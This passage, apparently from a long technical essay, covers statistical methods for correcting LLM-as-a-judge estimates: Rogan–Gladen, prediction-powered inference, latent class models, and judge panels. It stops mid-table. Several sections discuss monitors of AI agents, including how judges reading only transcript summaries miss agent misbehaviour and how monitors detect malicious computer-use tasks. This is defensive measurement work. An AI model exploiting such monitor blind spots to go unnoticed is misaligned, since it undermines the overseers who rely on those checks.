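*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Using the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none of the 56 pairings on questions with images. These counts favor the judges because they leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label.

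A judge's overall accuracy was a poor measure of its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of these questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would be nearly as accurate.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the 200 labels only to measure the judge's error rates. But the labels also show directly that about 60% of answers are right, and prediction-powered inference uses that information too. It starts with the judge's 65% pass rate on the 1,000 unlabelled answers. On the 200 labelled answers, the judge passed 66% and the person passed 60%, so the judge's pass rate was 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 from 65 gives an estimate of 59%.

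Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with Rogan–Gladen and with a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the judge receives:

estimate = person's pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

In the example this is 0.60 + λ × (0.65 − 0.66). The judge passed slightly more of the labelled answers than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled answers happened to be slightly better than average. The estimate therefore moves down from 60% by an amount that depends on λ.

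Ordinary prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that setting λ to 1 divided by Youden's index gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 60.0% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0.53 | 59.5% | ±5.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 59.0% | ±6.6 points |
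| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 58.3% | ±9.9 points |

PPI++ uses the λ that makes the margin smallest. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate relies only on the human labels, whereas the λ implied by Rogan–Gladen grows without limit. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no method can do better than PPI++ with the best λ. Their proofs assume that the answers labelled by a person were chosen at random.

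### When the calibration sample differs from the test set

Evaluators often don't choose answers to label at random. They may reuse labels from an earlier project, or collect extra failures to learn what mistakes the judge makes. The labeled sample may then differ from the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen method can correct for some of these differences when prediction-powered inference cannot.

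Suppose the 200 labelled answers come from harder questions, of which the system gets only 30% right, and the judge still has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The judge passes 48% of the labelled answers, which is 18 points too many. Prediction-powered inference subtracts 18 from 65 and gets 47%, well below the true 58%, because it assumes that the judge inflates the score by the same number of points in both sets. Rogan–Gladen still gives 58%, since it assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

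But that assumption may also be false, because harder questions could change the kinds of mistakes a system makes, and a judge finds some mistakes more easily than others. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias when it makes a study misleading. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons for it. Most tests apply a cut-off to a continuous measurement, and groups of patients differ in features such as disease severity. A test that reliably detects advanced disease may miss many early cases, so its sensitivity depends on the study's mix of early and advanced cases.

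Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed in a high-risk population typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a low-risk one. To illustrate how easily a study can create this problem, the researchers in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* removed 241 samples with intermediate antibody levels from their data, leaving 615 that were clearly positive or negative. Recruiting only obvious cases would have much the same effect.

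Suppose a judge rejects 90% of blatantly wrong answers but only 40% of subtly wrong ones. In the calibration sample, 60% of the wrong answers are blatant, so the judge's specificity there is 70%. A newer system is also right 58% of the time, but only 20% of its wrong answers are blatant, so the judge's specificity on its answers is 50%. The judge passes 73% of the new system's answers, and the correction, which still uses 70%, lowers this only to 72%. The estimate is 14 points too high because the new system's mistakes are harder for the judge to detect.

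One remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of case, correct each group's score and then combine the results. Lee and colleagues, for instance, suggest doing this for short and long responses. This method requires enough labels in every group, and the evaluator has to know which differences between cases affect the error rates.

### Comparing two systems

Differences in how a judge treats two systems matter most when the systems are similar in quality. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to know whether a change has improved its AI system. The old version gives acceptable answers 63% of the time and the new one 65%. The judge has a specificity of 95% for both, but its sensitivity is 90% for the old version and 87% for the new one.

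| | True rate | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 0.90 × 63 = 56.70 | 0.05 × 37 = 1.85 | 58.55% |
| New version | 65% | 0.87 × 65 = 56.55 | 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 | 58.30% |

A real gain of 2 points has become a measured loss of 0.25. If the judge had been equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain would have been 1.7 points, which is the true gain multiplied by Youden's index. Equal error rates shrink the difference but don't change its direction. Testing more answers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by unequal error rates.

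Schultzberg recommends having people label answers from both versions so that the evaluator can estimate the difference or put a limit on it. A difference of 3 points is hard to detect, though, because the evaluator would need roughly 870 correct answers from each version to have an even chance of finding it statistically significant.

Measuring the judge's error rates on only one system takes less work than measuring them on both. But if the same rates are used to correct both scores, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by Youden's index, so the correction can't change which system comes first. If the raw scores put the two systems in the wrong order, the corrected scores keep that order and make the gap look larger.

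### A reversed result on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested shared corrections on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge saw a question and a model's reasoning, but not the letter the model chose, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A third of the questions formed the calibration sample. The shared correction applied each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models, while PPI++ used the same total number of labels, taken from both models' answers.

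The last four columns give Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | Youden's index on Gemma 3 | Youden's index on Qwen | True | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
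| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges scored it far below Qwen. One judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Under the shared correction, Gemma 3's low pass rate counted as evidence of wrong answers, so its accuracy was estimated at 24% when it was actually 77%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −49 to −19 points, which excludes zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the incorrect ranking.

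Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but made the gap about three times too large.

Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when the index is low or the difference is large. In biology, both the index and the difference gave clear warning. But a small sample can easily miss a difference large enough to matter. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a gap that didn't exist.

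Opposite differences in sensitivity and specificity can also offset each other in Youden's index. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity as a judge was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The index differed by only 10 points, and the interval for that difference included zero. But both differences made the judge more lenient to Gemma 3, and the shared correction turned Gemma 3's true lead of 1.2 points into one of 20.8. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer.

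The design may have made the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. They had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the labels recorded only whether the final letter was correct. If a judge followed its instructions and rejected a correct answer because the reasoning was bad, its decision was marked wrong. If Gemma 3 more often reached the right letter without explaining it well, that could account for some of the difference in biology.

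### When the labellers read the same record

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. In MMLU-Pro, the labels come from an answer key. In many evaluations of images or agents' actions, they come from people who read the same caption or log as the judge.

The correction then estimates how many answers those people would pass if they labelled all of them. Suppose the 65% pass rate is for answers about photographs, and the people who labelled the 200 answers saw only captions. The corrected 58% estimates the share of answers that caption readers would pass, and it can't account for facts the captions leave out. Hiring more people to read the captions would narrow the interval around 58% but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the truth.

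The labels can also depend on the judge. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labellers towards agreeing with it. This makes the judge look more accurate than it is, so the correction removes too little of its error.

If evaluators know how often the labellers are wrong, they can apply the same formula a second time, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains. Suppose people reading captions pass 95% of the answers that are really right and 15% of those that are really wrong. Then

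θ = (0.583 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.433 / 0.80 = 0.54

The judge's raw score was 65%, caption readers would pass 58%, and about 54% of the answers are actually right.

The two human error rates have to come from evidence that the captions don't contain. Evaluators could check a random sample of the labels against the original photographs. For an agent's work, they could inspect the files it changed or run the task again. They could also change some right answers to wrong ones and count how many the caption readers pass. But these planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, which is another form of spectrum bias.

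The paper also mentions repeated labelling as a way to approximate a trusted reference. This can catch careless mistakes but not gaps in the captions.

The second correction adds its own uncertainty. If someone checks 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones against the photographs, the margin around the 54% is about 15 points, compared with 10 points around the 58%. When nobody can do this check, the evaluator can only try a range of error rates.

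If the labelled answers are a random sample of the test answers, estimating the share of right answers this way doesn't require the judge's errors to be independent of the labellers' errors. Correcting the judge's sensitivity and specificity does require that independence.

Faulty labels also weaken the main advantage of Rogan–Gladen, which is that evaluators can reuse the judge's error rates on a system with a different success rate. When the labels contain errors, the measured error rates change with the share of right answers, even if the judge and the labellers behave as before. Suppose the judge's errors are independent of the labellers', and the evaluator reuses the rates of 90% and 70% on a system that is really right 80% of the time. The judge passes 84% of its answers. The first correction gives 90%, although caption readers would pass only 79%. The second gives 94%, although only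 80% are right. Labelling a new random sample of the new system's answers would avoid this problem.

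## Estimating accuracy with no trusted reference

All the corrections so far need trusted labels for at least a sample of outputs. Without such labels, evaluators can still run several judges on the same outputs and count how often they agree. A latent class model treats the true status of each output as a hidden, or latent, variable and uses those counts to estimate the failure rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The simplest version assumes that the judges are conditionally independent, which is rarely true of judges who read the same record.

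### Three judges and seven unknowns

Suppose three judges, A, B and C, each flag or pass every answer in a large set. There are eight possible patterns of verdicts. Their shares add up to 100%, so seven are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the failure rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Assuming the judges are conditionally independent, Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derive formulas that give the unknowns directly from the shares.

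Suppose A flags 26% of answers, B flags 24% and C flags 22%. A and B overlap on 15.2% of answers, A and C on 13.4%, and B and C on 12%. All three flag the same 10.16%.

If A and B had nothing to do with each other, they would both flag 0.26 × 0.24 = 6.24% of answers. The real figure is 8.96 percentage points higher. Under conditional independence, the only possible reason is that both judges respond to the truth, so

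excess for A and B = p(1 − p) × JA × JB

where p is the failure rate and JA and JB are the judges' Youden's indexes. The excess is 7.68 points for A and C and 6.72 points for B and C. Multiplying A's two excesses and dividing by the third cancels out the other judges:

0.0896 × 0.0768 / 0.0672 = 0.1024 = p(1 − p) × JA²

Finding p takes one more equation, which comes from the three-way agreement. For each answer, count a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, subtract each judge's flag rate from that judge's verdict, and multiply the three results. The average over all answers is 0.03226. Dividing it by the square root of the three excesses multiplied together cancels out every judge's accuracy:

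0.03226 / √(0.0896 × 0.0768 × 0.0672) = 1.5 = (1 − 2p) / √[p(1 − p)]

This gives a failure rate of 20%. A's index is then √(0.1024 / 0.16) = 0.8, its sensitivity is 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 90%, and its false-alarm rate is 0.26 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 10%. The same steps give a sensitivity of 80% for B and 70% for C, both with a specificity of 90%. The shares in this example were calculated from these error rates, so the method recovered all seven unknowns without any labels.

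A second solution fits equally well: 80% of the answers are failures, and A flags only 10% of them but 90% of the good answers. The model can sort answers into two groups, but the verdicts don't show which group contains the failures. Statisticians call this label switching and usually resolve it by assuming that the judges are better than chance.

That assumption can be wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) tested seven language models as judges in 42 settings. In seven of the settings, the judge had a Youden's index of zero or less, meaning it was no better than chance. The latent class model's ranking of the answers was worse than chance in those seven settings and no others.

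With only two judges, there are three free shares and five unknowns, so many solutions fit the same table. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* ran into this problem with two tests for infected foot wounds. Its estimates depended on the starting values, and it had to add a third test. The same problem may explain why the Dawid–Skene method, described below, gave poor results with two annotators in the chest X-ray study by Fytas and colleagues.

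### Two judges in two populations

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough if researchers use them in two populations with different prevalences. Two tests have four possible combinations of positive and negative results, and the shares of these combinations sum to one, so each population provides three free shares. The two populations together provide six, matching the six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities.

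According to *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), the method assumes that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations and that the tests are conditionally independent. The prevalences must also differ, because otherwise the second table only repeats the first. An AI company could try this by running two monitors on ordinary use and on a set of difficult tasks where agents misbehave more often. But misbehaviour on the difficult tasks may be easier or harder to spot, in which case the monitors' sensitivity would differ between the two sets.

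*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses a use of the method outside medicine. In a study of American trials in the 1950s, trial judges reported the verdict they would have given without a jury. Gastwirth and Sinclair later analyzed 411 of these trials, treating burglary and car theft cases as the two populations. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and convicted about 1% of innocent ones, while the judges would have acquitted about 1% of the guilty and convicted none of the innocent.

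The last estimate has a standard error of 40 percentage points, so it shows almost nothing. The trial judge and the jury also heard the same evidence, so a convincing false witness could have misled both. Spencer points out that "guilty" is itself ambiguous here. If someone committed a crime but the prosecution didn't prove it, the correct legal verdict is not guilty.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

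The formulas for three judges don't extend easily to larger panels, missing verdicts or scales with more than two grades. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more general method that alternates between estimating which answers are wrong and estimating how accurate the judges are. The table shows the first two rounds for six answers.

| Answer | A | B | C | Chance it is wrong: start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
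|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | Flag | Flag | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | Flag | Flag | Pass | 67% | 89% | 98% |
| 3 | Flag | Pass | Pass | 33% | 25% | 23% |
| 4 | Pass | Pass | Flag | 33% | 11% | 2% |
| 5 and 6 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The starting guess for each answer is the share of judges who flagged it. These guesses add up to 2.33 wrong answers out of six, a failure rate of 38.9%.

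The algorithm then estimates the judges' error rates as if the guesses were labels. A flagged answers 1, 2 and 3, which together count as 1 + 0.67 + 0.33 = 2 wrong answers out of an estimated total of 2.33, so its sensitivity is 2 / 2.33 = 86%. B's is 71% and C's is 57%. Their specificities, calculated the same way, are 73%, 91% and 82%.

Next, it uses these rates to update the chance that each answer is wrong. Only A flagged answer 3. The probability of this pattern together with the answer being wrong, and then together with it being right, is

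wrong: 0.389 × 0.857 × 0.286 × 0.429 = 0.041

right: 0.611 × 0.273 × 0.909 × 0.818 = 0.124

The new chance that it is wrong is therefore 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.124) = 25%. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Answers 3 and 4 have one flag each, so they start with the same estimated probability of being wrong. Answer 4's probability soon falls almost to zero because its only flag came from C, who agrees least with the others. If the rounds continue, answer 3's probability also falls to zero, and so does the algorithm's estimate of B's error rate. Six answers are too few to support that estimate.

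Even with plenty of data, the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, ran their models from 100 sets of starting values to guard against this.

In these calculations, a judge gets credit for agreeing with the others, which makes sense if the truth is the only reason they agree.

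### When every judge reads the same record

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 agent transcripts contain misbehaviour, and three judges read only a written summary of each. The summaries show the misbehaviour in 1,400 of the bad transcripts and wrongly report it in 160 of the 8,000 good ones, so they have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%. Each judge reads a summary correctly 95% of the time, whatever it contains, and their reading errors are independent.

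A latent class model fits these verdicts perfectly. It reports that 15.6% of the transcripts contain misbehaviour and that every judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. All of this is correct as a description of the summaries, since 1,560 of them report misbehaviour. But the true rate of misbehaviour is 20%, and each judge's real accuracy is

sensitivity = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

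specificity = 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.93

The three judges' verdicts are conditionally independent given what the summary shows, but not given what the agent did. Each judge flags 68% of the bad transcripts. If the verdicts were independent given what the agent did, all three judges would flag 0.68³ = 31% of the bad transcripts, but all three flag 60%. An evaluator could discover this dependence only by finding out which transcripts are bad.

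Adding judges who read the same summaries makes the problem harder to notice. The table shows what happens if the evaluator takes a majority vote.

| Judges | Sensitivity of the vote according to the model | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 69.7% |
| 9 | 99.997% | 70.0% |

A larger panel corrects its members' reading mistakes, but it can't recover the 600 failures that the summaries leave out. With four or more judges, the evaluator can test whether the verdicts fit the independence assumption. Here they would fit, because the judges read the summaries independently.

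We can add a fourth judge to the three readers, one who watches everything the agent does and never makes a mistake. This judge flags 1,400 of the 1,560 transcripts whose summaries report misbehaviour, and passes 7,840 of the other 8,440. The model therefore gives the only perfect judge a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93%, both lower than any of the readers'. If there were two such judges, they would always agree with each other, including on the 600 failures missing from the summaries. No model with a single hidden yes-or-no status and independent judges could fit that pattern. The poor fit would show the evaluator that something was wrong, but not which group to believe.

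The readers' verdicts would also look the same in two very different cases. In the first, the summaries are perfect, 15.6% of the transcripts are bad, and each judge's real sensitivity is 95%. In the second, 30% of the transcripts are bad, the summaries catch only half of them (with a specificity of 99.1%), and each judge's real sensitivity is 50%. The sensitivity is therefore not identifiable from the verdicts, however many there are.

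Spencer proves a general version of this result, building on work by Uebersax. If the judges do at least as well as chance on whatever the hidden variable represents, and the truth has no further effect on their verdicts once that variable is fixed, then the model's estimates of their error rates can never be higher than the real rates. Both conditions hold here. The judges miss 5% of the bad transcripts whose summaries report the misbehaviour and 95% of those whose summaries don't, so their overall miss rate must be at least 5%. In this example it is 32%.

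Spencer calls this gap "invalidity" and separates it from sampling error. Collecting more transcripts reduces the sampling error but leaves the invalidity unchanged.

A survey of University of Maryland graduates shows how far a model's estimate of error can be from the true rate. Researchers asked 954 people about failing grades in three ways and compared the answers with the university's records. For the question "Did you ever receive a grade of 'D' or 'F' for a class?", a latent class model estimated that 2.1% of those with such a grade failed to report it, while the records showed that 26.2% did. For a question about their worst grade, the figures were 1.2% and 25.0%. People who had forgotten a bad grade, or preferred not to mention it, probably gave consistent answers to both questions, and the model treated that consistency as accuracy.

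### The medical critics

Pepe and Janes could make a similar check for three hearing tests given to 666 subjects, because a gold standard showed who had impaired hearing.

| | Latent class model | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| Specificity of the three tests | 87%, 87%, 69% | 60%, 64%, 46% |

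The model greatly overestimated the accuracy of all three tests. It estimated that people who tested positive on all three had a 99% chance of having impaired hearing, but only 63% of them did. For people who tested negative on all three, it estimated a chance below 1%, but 23% of them had impaired hearing.

With only three tests, the researchers could not have detected a failure of conditional independence from the results, because seven unknowns can fit seven free shares exactly even when the assumption is false. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the journal version of their paper, Pepe and Janes conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. They also object that a disease defined only by a pattern of test results has no clinical definition, so it's unclear what the tests are supposed to detect.

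With more tests, a model can include extra terms that let some of the tests' errors depend on each other. But several kinds of dependence may fit the data equally well. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the estimated error rates depend on which kind the researcher assumes, and that researchers can rarely tell from the data which is right. The review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also reports models that fit well but give different sensitivities and specificities.

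### When the method is still worth using

Researchers who use these models often compare them with a worse method, treating an imperfect reference as perfect. Asselineau and colleagues studied five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, in 623 patients. The usual reference test is growing the bacteria from a stool sample, but the bacteria are fragile and sometimes die before anyone can detect them.

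A model in which all five tests were conditionally independent clearly did not fit the data. Three of the tests use antibodies to detect the bacteria, so the researchers added a term that allowed the errors of those three to be correlated. This version fitted best, although two pairs of tests still agreed more or less often than it predicted. Its estimates were 82% for the sensitivity of the culture test, and 97% or higher for both the sensitivity and specificity of the two best antibody tests. Treating culture as perfect would have made all the other tests look worse.

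This is a good use of the method, because culture and the antibody tests work differently and the researchers had a biological reason for the dependence they allowed between tests. But all five tests on a patient used the same stool sample. If an infected patient's sample contained no trace of the bacteria, every test would miss the infection, and the model would probably classify the patient as uninfected.

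Knowledge from outside the data can also help. In a Bayesian version of the model, researchers start with a range of plausible values for some error rates, perhaps because earlier studies show that a test almost never gives false positives. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable* applied latent class analysis to tests for tuberculosis outside the lungs and recommends giving the method more consideration for this reason. With the agent summaries, an evaluator could likewise enter a range for how many failures the summaries omit. The verdicts contain no information about that number, so the result would depend on how good the range was.

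The most useful addition is a sample of cases with known status. According to a research summary from NIH, the US medical research agency, a follow-up to Albert and Dodd's paper found that even a small percentage of such cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. When Zhang and Martinez used language-model judges, labelling 10% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points in settings where the judge was better than chance. They note that this overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled answers so that the share of correct ones roughly matched that of the whole set. The labels didn't help the model decide which individual answers were right.

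Someone has to check these cases against the truth. If they compared 200 random transcripts with what the agent really did, they would find about 40 bad ones, of which each judge would have flagged about 27. That puts each judge's sensitivity at about 68%, with a margin of about 14 points, which is precise enough to rule out 95%. Checking the same transcripts against their summaries instead would appear to confirm the 95%.

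### Repeated verdicts from one judge

An evaluator with only one language model may run it ten times on each answer and treat the results as ten judges. Zhang and Martinez tested this on 250 answers to reasoning questions, each of which people had labelled as correct or incorrect. When a model misjudged an answer once, it tended to misjudge it again. If the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer is r, then

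effective number of verdicts = N / [1 + (N − 1) × r]

For one model, Qwen3-8B, r was 0.71 under the standard prompt, so ten verdicts provided only as much information as 1.35 independent ones. Adding more verdicts could raise that figure to at most 1.41.

A latent class model that assumed independence treated this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the judge's total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 settings, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

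Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model, which allows some answers to be harder to judge than others. Each answer has its own probability of acceptance, drawn from one distribution if the answer is correct and from another if it is incorrect. The model needs at least five verdicts per answer. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, its intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 settings, but they were about twelve times wider. The model still performs poorly when a judge almost always repeats its verdict. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate of 25%, it underestimated that rate by about 19 points.

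The beta-binomial model can account for one judge's tendency to repeat its mistakes, but it wouldn't detect a faulty record. If a judge read each agent summary ten times and its mistakes were independent, the model would estimate almost no correlation and a misbehaviour rate of about 15.6%.

### Panels of language models

Other recent methods combine verdicts from different models acting as judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for hidden influences that affect many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers, and for direct links between particular judges. In scores for peer reviews, one of the hidden influences it found had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

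CARE was compared with simpler methods on 12 datasets, using panels of 11 to 20 small models. It had the lowest error on all six tasks with numerical scores and the highest accuracy on five of the six with yes-or-no labels or preferences. The reported error reduction of up to 26.8% is relative to a majority vote, and the reduction relative to the best alternative on the same task was about 8%. Dawid–Skene did better than a majority vote on some tasks, but on two sets of safety-related preferences it was right only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the vote.

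By default, CARE treats the strongest hidden influence on the judges as quality. If every judge strongly prefers long answers, it could treat length as quality. When this is a danger, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose which influence is quality. That wouldn't help with the agent summaries, because the truth affects the judges only through the summary, and there is no second influence to choose.

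*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the Ising model from physics, which gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly they tend to vote together. The best rule is still a weighted vote if these numbers are the same for good and bad answers. If they differ, the pattern of agreement among the judges is also evidence of whether an answer is good.

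Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that wrongly assuming judges are independent can greatly reduce accuracy. In one example, each judge alone is no better than a coin toss, but the judges tend to agree on one kind of answer and not on the other. A method that assumes independence can extract nothing from their votes, while one that accounts for this pattern makes almost no errors once there are enough judges. In another example, each judge is better than chance, but most of them are wrong together on some answers, and the method that assumes independence treats their agreement as strong evidence that they are right.

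The proofs compare methods that are given the judges' behavior on each kind of answer. Without labels, an evaluator has to estimate that behavior from the votes. The judges of the agent summaries vote exactly as independent judges would if the summaries were the truth, so the model would fit perfectly even with every pairwise number at zero. The model therefore couldn't reveal the omissions either.

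*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) instead addresses how to weight judges when there are only a few hundred items. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene estimates a table of 25 probabilities for each judge. AGORA needs five numbers for each judge on each quality being rated, one for reliability and four for the judge's cutoffs between grades. It also uses the correlation between qualities such as coherence and relevance. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than those of the other methods that combine scores.

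AGORA allows dependence between the qualities but assumes that the judges are independent given an item's true quality. It can't detect an error that all the judges share, and it gives the most weight to judges whose ratings follow whatever the panel has in common. A judge who had seen the original photograph could therefore lose influence by disagreeing with a panel of caption readers.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) defines its hidden variable as the panel's consensus rather than the truth. The method estimates how risky each majority verdict is, partly by changing the order of the answers or the grading instructions and checking whether the judges' verdicts change. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the panel was wrong on 23% of items overall but on only 6% of the half that the method rated safest. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that one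 of their three warning signs, the panel's uncertainty, can't identify errors that all the judges share. Changing the order or the instructions may expose some of those errors, but the judges would still be reading the same record and could still all repeat its mistakes.

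## Giving judges better evidence

Evaluators can work around the limits of a shared record by giving judges better evidence or by asking people questions they can answer more reliably.

### Choosing what goes into the record

An agent that browses the web can leave behind dozens of screenshots. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, found that their judge did better with a written extract than with all of the screenshots. Their benchmark tests whether an agent's answer rests on something that appeared on its screen. In one run, an agent asked for WebMD's view of burnout replied that WebMD recognizes it as a real medical condition. The agent had reached only a page of search results on subjects such as "Diabetes Burnout".

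The evaluation has three steps. The judge model first copies the visible text from the screenshots and describes icons, badges and product photos, without deciding whether the agent succeeded. It then splits the agent's answer into claims and looks for lines in this extract that might support each one. It does the same for a list of facts that human annotators said the agent had to check. Finally, it decides whether those lines are sufficient.

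The researchers compared this method with three ways of using the screenshots directly, keeping the model and the agents' runs the same. The table shows how often the judge agreed with human labels.

| What the judge received | Runs of 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the screenshots | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All the screenshots, shrunk to fit | 72% | 64% | 68% |
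| Screenshots in small batches, plus text from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Screenshots in small batches only | 63% | 58% | 58% |

An ideal judge could not do better with the extract than with the screenshots, but a real judge has limited attention. Shrinking the screenshots blurs small details, and working in batches makes it hard to connect a price on one page with a condition on another.

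Suppose one screen decides a case, and a judge looking through all the screenshots notices the decisive detail 65% of the time. If an extract preserves that detail 92% of the time, and the judge notices it 97% of the time when the extract includes it, the judge finds it in 0.92 × 0.97 = 89% of cases. A stronger judge that noticed 95% of such details in the screenshots would do worse with the extract, which omits 8% of them. The result in *EVIDENT* comes from one model, Qwen3-VL-235B, and may not hold for models better at reading long series of images.

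Some of the remaining errors come from the extraction step. One agent recommended a table from a furniture site, citing its round top and slim legs, both visible in the product photo. Extraction lost these details, and all three judge models that Nam and colleagues tried failed to recognize the answer as fully supported. The main judge's agreement with people was 86% on tasks that depended on images, compared with 93% and 95% on the other two kinds.

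Judges and human annotators sometimes disagreed for reasons unrelated to the record. When an agent searched a weather site and reported no storm warning for Oklahoma City, the human annotator accepted the search result as evidence, but two of the judges did not, because the agent had not opened the city's alerts page.

Summaries can also help a monitor see a pattern across many small actions. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether models could detect misuse by agents that had been given malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall. Single commands often look innocent. For example, creating a folder and copying photographs into it could be a backup or the first step of a theft. The researchers tried a method from Anthropic in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then combines the summaries into a report of the overall pattern.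 The monitors' average accuracy had been 77%, and this method improved their results by up to 13%.

These figures cover only malicious tasks, so they measure only sensitivity. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, and some of the improvement could come from monitors flagging more tasks of every kind. Tian and colleagues had written harmless versions of the tasks for a different experiment. Running the monitors on those would have shown how often they raised false alarms.

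### Letting the judge look things up

Kumar and colleagues' judge needed only about 11% of a source once someone had picked the right sentences, but whoever writes an extract has to guess what the judge will need. Evaluators can avoid this guesswork by keeping the full record and letting the judge choose which parts to open. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of judge. A direct judge receives the whole record in one request, with a small version of every screenshot. An agentic judge receives a folder of files, along with software tools. It reads the list of actions and chooses which screenshots to open.

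The records are long, with a median of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Matching a recording with the other instruction in the pair gives a known failure. In one case the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the annotator draws a pentagon. The rest of the 115-step session follows the instruction, so the finished work looks complete.

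The table gives balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest cases. The last column gives the average number of screenshots the agentic judge opened per case across the whole benchmark.

| Model | Direct | Agentic | Screenshots opened |
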